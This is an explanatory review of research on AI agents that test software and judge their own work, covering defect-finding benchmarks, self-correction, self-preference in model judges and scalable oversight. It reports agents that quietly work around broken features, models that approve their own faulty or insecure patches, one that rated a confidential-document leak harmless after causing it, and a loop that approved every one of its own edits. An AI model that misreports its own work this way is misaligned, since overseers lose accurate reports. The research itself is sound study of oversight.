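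Agents don't always run their programs, even when they can. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often each model ran its own demonstration script before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash in none. These are older models, and running a script is a much weaker check than using an interface.

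A developer can tell the agent how to test the product. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes detailed instructions for a reviewing agent. The agent must run the product through the same interface its users would, and confirm that clicking or submitting something changes the result. It must also work out the expected answer from the specification, not from the builder's code, so that it doesn't repeat the builder's mistake. Instructions like these might have prevented some of the failures in the data table study, but they help less if the reviewer can't tell a defect from normal behaviour.

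Testing a product by using it isn't always better than reading its code. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 test web applications in three ways, and reported two overall measures, the R-score and P-score. The model got 42.6 and 38.3 when it controlled a browser by writing scripts, 35.9 and 10.6 when it read the code without opening a browser, and 32.9 and 27.8 when it used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Its R-score was lower with a mouse and keyboard than when reading the code because it had trouble locating things on the screen.

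### Testing without a list of what to check

*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents find defects when testing is their only job. The researchers used Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, to make 100 applications, such as shops and booking systems. People wrote a list of checks for each application and carried them out. The applications failed 448 of the 1,750 checks. The failure rate is high partly because the researchers kept changing any application that had fewer than three defects.

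To test each application, an agent read the original request and wrote its own checklist of up to 20 items, each with an action and an expected result. It then worked through the checklist in a browser and marked each item pass or fail. Another model matched the agent's items to the human checks.

All ten models in this March 2026 study scored below 30% on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. The best was GPT-5.1, with a precision of 25.8% and a recall of 33.3%. If those percentages applied to all the checks together, the results would look like this:

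| | Reported as defects | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 149 | 299 | 448 |
| Working correctly | 429 | 873 | 1,302 |
| Total | 578 | 1,172 | 1,750 |

A developer would have to read 578 reports to find 149 real defects, and would still miss twice as many. The applications failed 25.6% of the checks, so a tester that reported a third of the checks at random would do about as well. It would find a third of the defects, and 25.6% of its reports would be correct.

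These counts are only illustrative. A precision of 25.8% and a recall of 33.3% give an F1 of 29.1%, but the published F1 is 26.4%, probably because the researchers averaged scores across applications. Some other models were more selective. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, had a precision of 34.8%, clearly better than random, but found only 24.6% of the defects.

The agents often mistook a slow page update for a defect, and they tended to mark an item as a pass when they saw no clear evidence either way. Their instructions were to read the page's underlying structure and not to look at screenshots, so they couldn't see what a user would see.

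### Rules that nobody wrote down

Part of the difficulty lay in deciding what to check. When Kong and colleagues gave the agents the human checklists, the scores rose sharply.

| | Precision, own checklist | Recall, own checklist | Precision, human checklist | Recall, human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8% | 33.3% | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 19.7% | 61.0% | 47.4% |

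The agents' own lists often left out rules that the request didn't state. Someone who asks for a meeting-room booking system may never say that two people can't book the same room at the same time, but everyone who uses it will expect this. An agent that tests only what the request mentions will book a room and see a confirmation, but it won't try to book the same room again for the same time, so it will miss the defect.

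The models' lists covered 76% to 83% of the human checks on the main functions, but only 40% to 54% of those on rules and invalid input. The gap is surprising, because the instructions asked for checks on rules and invalid input and gave the double booking of a meeting room as an example. Once a rule was on the list, though, it was relatively easy to test, because the app either accepts a second booking or rejects it. With the human checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 66.7% on rules and 34.5% on main functions.

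The comparison somewhat favors the people, who revised their lists while using the application, whereas the models wrote theirs from the request alone. An agent that explored the product first might list more things to check.

Agents do better when the human checks stay closer to the request. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), automatically generated tests covered 88.9% of 647 human checks for another set of web applications. Many of the missed checks again involved details the request left out, such as confirmation messages, notifications and the order of items. In a separate trial with 40 cases, the testing agent caught every real defect and raised five false alarms.

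### Agents that work around a defect

Most agents that can operate an app learned to do so by completing tasks, which is poor preparation for testing. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two bad habits that this training encourages. If a button doesn't work, the agent either looks for another way to finish the task without reporting the defect, or mistakes the defect for its own misclick and tries again.

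In one of their examples, the "Clear Completed" button in a to-do app fails to remove the completed tasks. A person who pressed it would probably be annoyed and might give up. An agent that deletes the tasks one by one gets the right result, so the app's developers never learn that the button is broken.

To measure whether agents find defects, researchers collected 26 real defects from 12 Android apps and wrote 143 tasks that would lead an agent to them. They told existing agents to act as test engineers and report anything wrong. The best, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reported the defect in only 16.7% of tasks, or 27.0% if it had three attempts at each.

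GUITester divides the work among four agents. One plans the task and adds steps meant to expose faults, such as submitting an empty search. A second operates the app. A third checks for anything unexpected after each action and stops the work if it finds something, but doesn't try to explain it. The fourth studies screenshots that mark where the second agent clicked, and decides whether that agent or the app was at fault. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B operating the app, GUITester found the defect in 47.9% of tasks over three attempts.

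Separating noticing from explaining probably helped, because the agent trying to finish the task could no longer dismiss a problem. But the other three roles used larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus, so some of the improvement may come from them. GUITester also raised false alarms, sometimes reporting pages that took six or seven seconds to load. Making it wait longer would slow testing and could cause it to miss faults that appear only briefly.

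### Working out what should be true at each step

*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to telling defects from normal behaviour. Its system divides a written requirement into steps, infers what should be true before and after the action in each step, and writes both conditions as small pieces of code that a computer can check.

Suppose the step is to add a camera to a shopping cart, and the requirement says only that the camera should then be in the cart. WebTestPilot recognises that it has seen the cart page before and compares the two versions. It might check that:

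1. everything that was in the cart is still there;
2. the cart now also contains one camera, with the name and price shown on the product page;
3. the new subtotal equals the old subtotal plus the price of the camera.

A tester that checked only whether the camera was in the cart would miss a shop that added it twice or charged the wrong price. Because the expectations are written in code, the model also doesn't have to judge the whole page from a general impression. When the researchers showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the cart contained only one item, they got seven different answers.

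The researchers tested WebTestPilot with GPT-4.1 on four established web applications, planting one bug for each of 100 written requirements. Its precision and recall were both 96%, compared with 26% and 69% for PinATA, an earlier testing agent. It also detected 22 of 23 real bugs that they had reproduced from public reports, and found eight bugs in a warehouse system under development at China Mobile.

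These scores are much higher than those on WebTestBench mainly because the task is easier. Following each requirement brings the tester to a bug, and Teoh and colleagues assume that the requirements state every condition, action and expected result. WebTestPilot can infer that a subtotal should add up, but it will not test whether a room can be double-booked unless a requirement has it book the room twice. Its performance also depended on how the requirements were written. With GPT-4.1, it completed every test in one set as intended, but only 70% when the researchers removed a tenth of the sentences, summarised the text or changed its style.

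### Newer models find more

The most recent results are much better. In November 2026, *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 running web applications with no requirements or checklist. Each agent saw only screenshots and had 300 actions to explore an application and report what was wrong. The applications contained 95 planted defects, based on patterns in thousands of real bug fixes.

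| Agent | Defects found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in a simple test program | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same program | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same program | 25.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo in the same program | 6.3% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in planning and memory, while the simple program gave the model its last three screenshots, its notes and a list of the pages it had visited. The software around the model made a bigger difference than the choice between the two best models. Claude Code mainly helped Opus 5.5 recognise the defects it had triggered. Opus 5.5 reported 87.3% of them in Claude Code, compared with 61.5% in the simple program.

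The 72.6% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.1's 33.3% on WebTestBench, because the applications and defects were different. The 72.6% also measures only recall. False alarms are hard to count on the benchmark it comes from, because the applications may contain real bugs that nobody planted.

Even the best agent missed 26 of the 95 defects. About 5 of these never appeared on its screen. Another 11 were on a screen it visited, but it never did what was needed to trigger them. It triggered the remaining 10 but didn't report them. In one application, the "Create" button stopped working whenever there was text in the search box. None of the six models in the simple program found this defect, usually because they never tried to create anything during a search.

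Raising the limit from 300 actions to 500 helped the best agent only a little. Claude Code found 3.2 percentage points more of the defects, though Opus 5.5 in the simple program found 10.5 points more. Using several models helped less than using better software. Together, all six models in the simple program found 53 defects, fewer than Claude Code found alone, and there were 18 defects that no agent found. As with simulated users, adding testers helps little if they all overlook the same things.

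### Deciding what counts as a defect

Agents also missed visible defects because they assumed the behavior was intended. One application was supposed to close a form after the user created an item, but the form stayed open. An agent noticed this and assumed that the designers wanted people to create several items in a row. That guess was reasonable and would be right for some products. Other mistakes were less reasonable. An agent tested a converter that turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and noted that it "works normally".

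An agent can check the converter's results with arithmetic, but it can't tell from the screen alone whether the form should close. For that it needs a test oracle, a way to determine the correct behavior, which could come from a written requirement, an earlier version of the product, or knowledge of what its users are trying to do. Wang and colleagues had a reliable oracle because they kept a clean copy of each application, but a team building something new has no such copy.

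The same uncertainty affects repairs. When the researchers gave Claude Code its own correct reports and told it to fix the defects, it fixed 67 of 69. In one of the other two cases, Claude Code had reported that a "Reserve" button did nothing. It made the button scroll to the list of rooms, whereas the original button opened the checkout. Either would work, and which is better depends on whether people who press the button have already chosen a room.

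Nearly all the defects in these studies are cases where the product doesn't work as its designers intended. GUITester's collection is a partial exception because it includes user-experience defects, in which each control may work but the design of the whole task leads people to the wrong result or page. Existing agents found almost none of these. Even with three attempts, GUITester found at most 12.5% of those with a wrong result and 25% of those with a wrong page. Gao and colleagues explain that an agent can often spot a broken control from one screen, but has to reconsider the whole sequence of actions to recognise a badly designed task.

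A usability test can reveal a design flaw that participants don't recognise. If a form stays open after someone creates an item, even by design, that person may think the attempt failed and press "Create" again. An observer would then see two identical items in the list.

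## Do models judge their own work fairly?

An agent that overlooks a defect while building a product has another chance to notice it when reviewing the finished work. Whether the review helps depends on why the agent missed the defect.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

The 2023 paper *Self-Refine* reported that a model could improve some of its answers by criticising and then rewriting them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside information, and sometimes made their answers worse. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers often overstated self-correction by using impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. In some experiments, the gains depended on telling the model which answers were wrong, which kept it from changing right answers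 to wrong ones.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked which tasks models do better after checking their own work. Five models answered questions, then reviewed and revised their answers without outside help. Some questions were logic puzzles, in which the model had to find true and false values that satisfied a list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check.

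| Correct answers | Logic puzzles, before review | Logic puzzles, after review | Multiple-choice reasoning, before review | Multiple-choice reasoning, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

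Reviewing helped every model with the logic puzzles. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.8% of its answers and changed 13.3% from right to wrong. Reviewing did little good, and sometimes harm, on tasks with no clear way to check an answer, such as recommending a film. Judging whether a screen will confuse people is more like these tasks than like solving a logic puzzle.

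Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often check themselves unprompted. But once they have reached an answer, they rarely improve it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the checks made after a first answer confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's self-checks corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

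The evidence is more encouraging for errors in the middle of the reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of openly available models could correct errors planted there, even without special training in long reasoning. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because the model might never have made them itself.

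### Four reasons for a bad verdict

Suppose a hotel asks an agent for a page where guests can reserve a room. The agent builds one that charges guests the full price immediately, but the hotel wanted them to pay on arrival. The agent might approve its page for any of these reasons:

1. It has no information about how the hotel takes payment, so it can't tell that the page is wrong.
2. The page resembles what it would normally write, and it rates familiar work more highly.
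3. It reviews the page in the conversation in which it built it, and is lenient towards its own earlier turn.
4. It took "reserve" to mean "pay now", so it tests whether the payment goes through and finds that it does.

More than one of these causes can apply at once, and the approval looks the same whichever is responsible. To separate them, researchers change who wrote the work, how it is written, where it appears in the conversation or what evidence the judge sees.

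### Ignorance that looks like favouritism

Models acting as judges often choose their own answers over those of other models, which researchers call self-preference. This can be fair, because a good model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with known answers to check whether the preference is justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time.

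That 86% could be favouritism, or the model could simply have believed its answer. If so, it should be just as likely to choose the same kind of wrong answer from someone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

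On reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but self-preference accounted for only 6.5 percentage points of this. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to choose other models' wrong answers than its own. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. But Gemma 2 9B still showed 22.9 of its original 43.5 percentage points of self-preference on general requests.

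The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this when they used their control. Both could be right if reasoning helps a judge work out the correct answer but doesn't affect any remaining favouritism.

Some of the remaining bias may come from judges favoring a familiar style. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. They measured bias as the difference between the judge's verdicts and those of two other models. Rewriting reduced it from 18.7 points to 7.2 for a small version of Llama 3.1, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a large one. Most judges in these three studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for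 current models.

### The same code, seen fresh or as the model's own

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for this by keeping the work the same and changing how the conversation presented it. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (they count ten models but list eleven).

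In one experiment, models wrote patches, which are changes to a program's code, to fix reported bugs. They then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the project's tests showed which patches worked. A model could see its patch in three ways:

- **Fresh context.** The patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
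- **Same turn.** The model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

GPT-5 was worse at telling its working patches from its broken ones when it had written them in the same conversation. The AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random working patch above a random broken one, was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Its ratings were higher than in a fresh context, and they rose most for the broken patches, which a review is supposed to catch.

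Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches and scored 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. This suggests that GPT-5 was lenient partly because it had really written the patches. Developers who test a reviewer on code it didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own.

The bias was sometimes large. In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher risk rating given to the model's own action, were between a fifth and a tenth as common.

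Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code had no consistent effect on the bias. Stating who had written a patch also made little difference. In a fresh context, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody.

These tasks were short and simple, and a fresh context will not usually make a reviewer 99% accurate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models that reviewed finished code without information about its author judged it correctly only 53% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to BOBA's errors being harder to detect. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in one attempt, so some failures may have been obvious. BOBA's agents could test their code before submitting it, so the remaining errors were ones they had already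 overlooked.

### When a label does change the score

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reached a different conclusion about stated authorship. To rule out familiar writing style as an explanation, the researchers had models choose story ingredients, such as characters and events, instead of writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

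At first, the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They also found no significant effect when they kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between them.

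Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, and told the judge that each came from itself or from "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whether or not the label was true. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

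The two studies' results on stated authorship are closer than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and the shift for research proposals was about 2% of its scale's range. Khullar and colleagues treated differences of up to half a point, or 5% of their scale, as small. Chae and colleagues also collected 4,800 labelled ratings in their main experiment, enough to detect modest effects. Judges may also be easier to influence when they assess a story idea than when they assess the security of code.

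The studies conflict on whether models are more lenient towards work they actually produced. In Khullar and colleagues' coding tests, models were most lenient when judging something they had produced. In Chae and colleagues' labelled test, the true author made no significant difference. Perhaps the judges couldn't recognise their own selections, though a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues also never presented a selection as the judge's own earlier message. Testing both labels and earlier turns on the same work would help settle the question.

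### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model may also fail to correct itself because nobody has asked it to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own. If a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will typically correct it. If the model's own message says so, the model may just stop there. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot:

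blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error of its own / accuracy after the same error by the user)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, so these models often had the information they needed to correct their errors. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

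Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to them. That figure also comes from planted errors. When other models were shown their own natural errors as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a minimum estimate of how many they could have caught in their own work, and they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

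Reasoning seems to help more with this problem than with self-attribution bias. Tsui tested whether models start correcting themselves unprompted, whereas Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate their own work fairly when asked. A model can be good at correcting itself and still rate its own work leniently.

### Tests that repeat the misunderstanding

A model can also misjudge its work because it misunderstands what the work should do. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent wrote tests and code together and revised both as it ran them. Most of its failed programs passed its own tests but not the project's hidden ones, so the agent had often left the same behaviour out of both its code and its tests.

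Adding more tests may not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write programs to check other agents' solutions. Some of these checkers rejected valid solutions, for example because the bug fix was in a file the checker didn't allow. The agents tested their checkers only with fixes in the allowed files, so they never discovered the restriction.

A passing test can provide almost no evidence that an agent's code works. *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of a task. Of those that ended with the agent's tests passing, 52.9% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with a failing test. Agents usually dismissed their failing tests. They first checked whether the test had already failed on the original code in only 23 of 321 dismissals.

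Agents can often fix these problems once someone points them out. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) found 212 real software changes that later turned out to contain a defect. In one, a developer changed the testing tool Pytest to recognise separate Python environments by a standard marker file. But environments made with conda, a popular tool, don't have that file, so Pytest started running tests that belonged to other people's packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

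Eleven models attempted the original changes without any information about the defects. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect, the success rate rose to 91.2%. Asking agents to look ahead for problems raised Claude Opus 5's score by 11.3 points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular instructions for reviewing code didn't help. The cases were hard, since the original human developers had also missed the defects. But describing the defect removed most of the difficulty, so the models failed mainly because they didn't look for it.

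### A loop that counted every change as progress

A biased verdict does more damage when an agent builds on its own approved work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, a program estimated the number of sign-ups with a formula the agent couldn't see. The formula used four features: whether the page had a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text. The site started with an average of 33.3 estimated sign-ups.

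Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit, with three runs of six edits each.

| Who or what decided | Edits kept | Kept edits that reduced sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 of 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read all the files | 9 of 18 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The estimated number of sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

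The agent rated all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56% were not. In one run, its first three edits removed unnecessary steps and made the page clearer, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and other plausible features, which reduced sign-ups to 91.

The stronger model was stricter, but it still approved some edits that didn't help and rejected three of eight real improvements. It could judge whether an edit sounded sensible, but it couldn't find out how the edit affected sign-ups. On another task, where everyone could see the five written requirements, the stronger model approved no useless edits, while half of the edits the agent approved when judging itself achieved nothing.

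Outside evidence mainly helped by blocking harmful edits. When the agent received only the decision, without the number of sign-ups, the site still finished with 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full information. But this was a small pilot with one agent, and the evidence came from a formula, not from people. For example, the formula rewarded removing an email check, a change the stronger model sensibly rejected because it would let in unverified accounts. By definition, the third method couldn't keep a harmful edit, so its zero in the table was guaranteed.

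Park and Choi had seen a similar problem in a real web service. Over six weeks, an agent loop approved all 57 rounds of work it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. That case had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Which repair suits which cause

The studies suggest that the usual repairs work on different causes.

| Cause of the bad verdict | Fresh context | Another model | Evidence from running the product |
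|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the right answer | Doesn't help | Helps if that model has better information | Helps if the result shows the error |
| Preferring familiar text | Doesn't help | Often helps | Helps if the result doesn't depend on the judge's taste |
| Leniency towards its own earlier turn | Helps | Helps | May help, but the model can still excuse the result |
| Repeating the misunderstanding | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | Helps only if the result contradicts the misunderstanding |

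A fresh context is easy to provide, but its benefits can be small. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse, and a second review there scored 21.7%. All three scores are low. A fresh reviewer can also be lenient towards work that isn't its own, as Rajasekaran's untuned evaluator was.

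Another model is less likely to favor the first model's style or decisions, but it may make some of the same errors. A team that can't use another model could rewrite the work in a neutral style before the review. This would be easier for a document than for a working application.

Outside feedback helps models correct their work even when it contains little detail. Without feedback, BOBA's agents completed 51% of chains of 20 connected programming requests. This rose to 59% when they were told that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the work after each failed request. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their overlooked errors when they learned only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. *AhaPro* (2026) similarly cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the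 error was. But with repairs, a previously passing test broke in 3 to 9 percentage points more of BOBA's chains.

BOBA's messages were reliable because they came from tests based on the real developers' work. But an agent that runs its own product has to decide for itself whether the result is right. On the hotel's page, it would see the payment go through, as it expected. To learn that the page is wrong, it would need to hear from the hotel or from a guest who hadn't expected to pay yet.

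## What this means for overseeing AI work that people cannot check themselves

People who supervise AI often don't get the kind of complaint that a hotel soon gets from a guest when its booking page charges too early. The work may be too long, too plentiful or too difficult for them to check, and they may have to approve it before anyone has used it. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways to supervise such work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Simulated users are one possible method, because they can try out far more products than people have time for.

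### Is judging work easier than producing it?

Proposals for scalable oversight usually assume that judging work is easier than producing it. A person might need a day to find a bug in a program but only a minute to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) relies on this assumption. If a model can list possible flaws, a person only has to check the list.

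The assumption that work is easier to check than to produce is weaker for fitness for use. An agent can build a hotel's booking page in minutes, but to find out whether guests can use it, the hotel has to recruit some and watch them try. Reading the code more carefully won't settle the question, because the answer depends on what happens when guests use the page.

The assumption still holds for specific criticisms. Suppose a model warns that guests will expect to pay on arrival. If 30% of guests would expect this, a test with five guests has an 83% chance of including at least one who does. The claim that no guest will have trouble is much harder to check, because five guests succeeding is only weak evidence for it. A model's criticism is therefore more useful to an overseer than its approval.

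### Critics that help people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise particular aspects of a text and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight of the model's criticisms to read. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately hidden.

| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
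| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Deliberately hidden flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of people's criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People found more flaws with help. They also made more criticisms in total, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid criticisms rose. By the study's figures, it went from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

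The models could also sometimes identify a bad answer without explaining what was wrong with it, so they seemed to have information about flaws that they left out of their criticisms. This makes them less useful to an overseer, who can check a stated flaw but can't do much with a low score alone.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it in four steps:

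1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several criticisms of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
4. Another model learns to predict such rankings, and training makes CriticGPT more likely to write criticisms that this model ranks highly.

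Planting the bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, perhaps because contractors agreed less about which criticisms of unaltered code were best.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. This supports the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than thinking of one. It also means a reviewer working this way will probably miss most of what the critic misses.

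McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read the report agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a report, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that low only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, and the contractors had just read its arguments.

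Agents newer than CriticGPT can find defects by operating whole applications. A more current question is whether a second model adds anything to the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on the 150 planted errors from the earlier study of reviews in a fresh context, in work written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing 43%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. The records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output, which makes the result harder to verify.

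### Errors that the tester shares with the builder

Suppose 10% of an agent's products are defective, and a tester catches 80% of the defective ones. Then 2% of all products are defective and get through. Now suppose half of the defects come from a misunderstanding that the tester shares, such as taking "reserve" to mean "pay now". The tester misses all of those and still catches 80% of the others. Then 6% of all products are defective and get through, 5% because of the shared misunderstanding and 1% because of ordinary misses.

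Adding testers helps much less in the second case. Let d be the share of products with a defect, s the share of defects that every tester is bound to miss, and c the chance that a tester catches any other defect. With n testers who are otherwise independent:

share that gets through = d × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)^n]

| Number of testers | No shared misunderstanding | Half of the defects come from one |
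|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

An overseer who sees only the testers' verdicts could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A single tester rejects 8% of products in the first case and 4% in the second, so the agent's work looks better in the second case even though the testing is worse.

Nobody has measured s for usability problems, but different models make many of the same mistakes on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. When models judged one another's answers, they overestimated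 the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that shares a model's wrong answer will mark it as correct.

Comparing mistakes is harder when models are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

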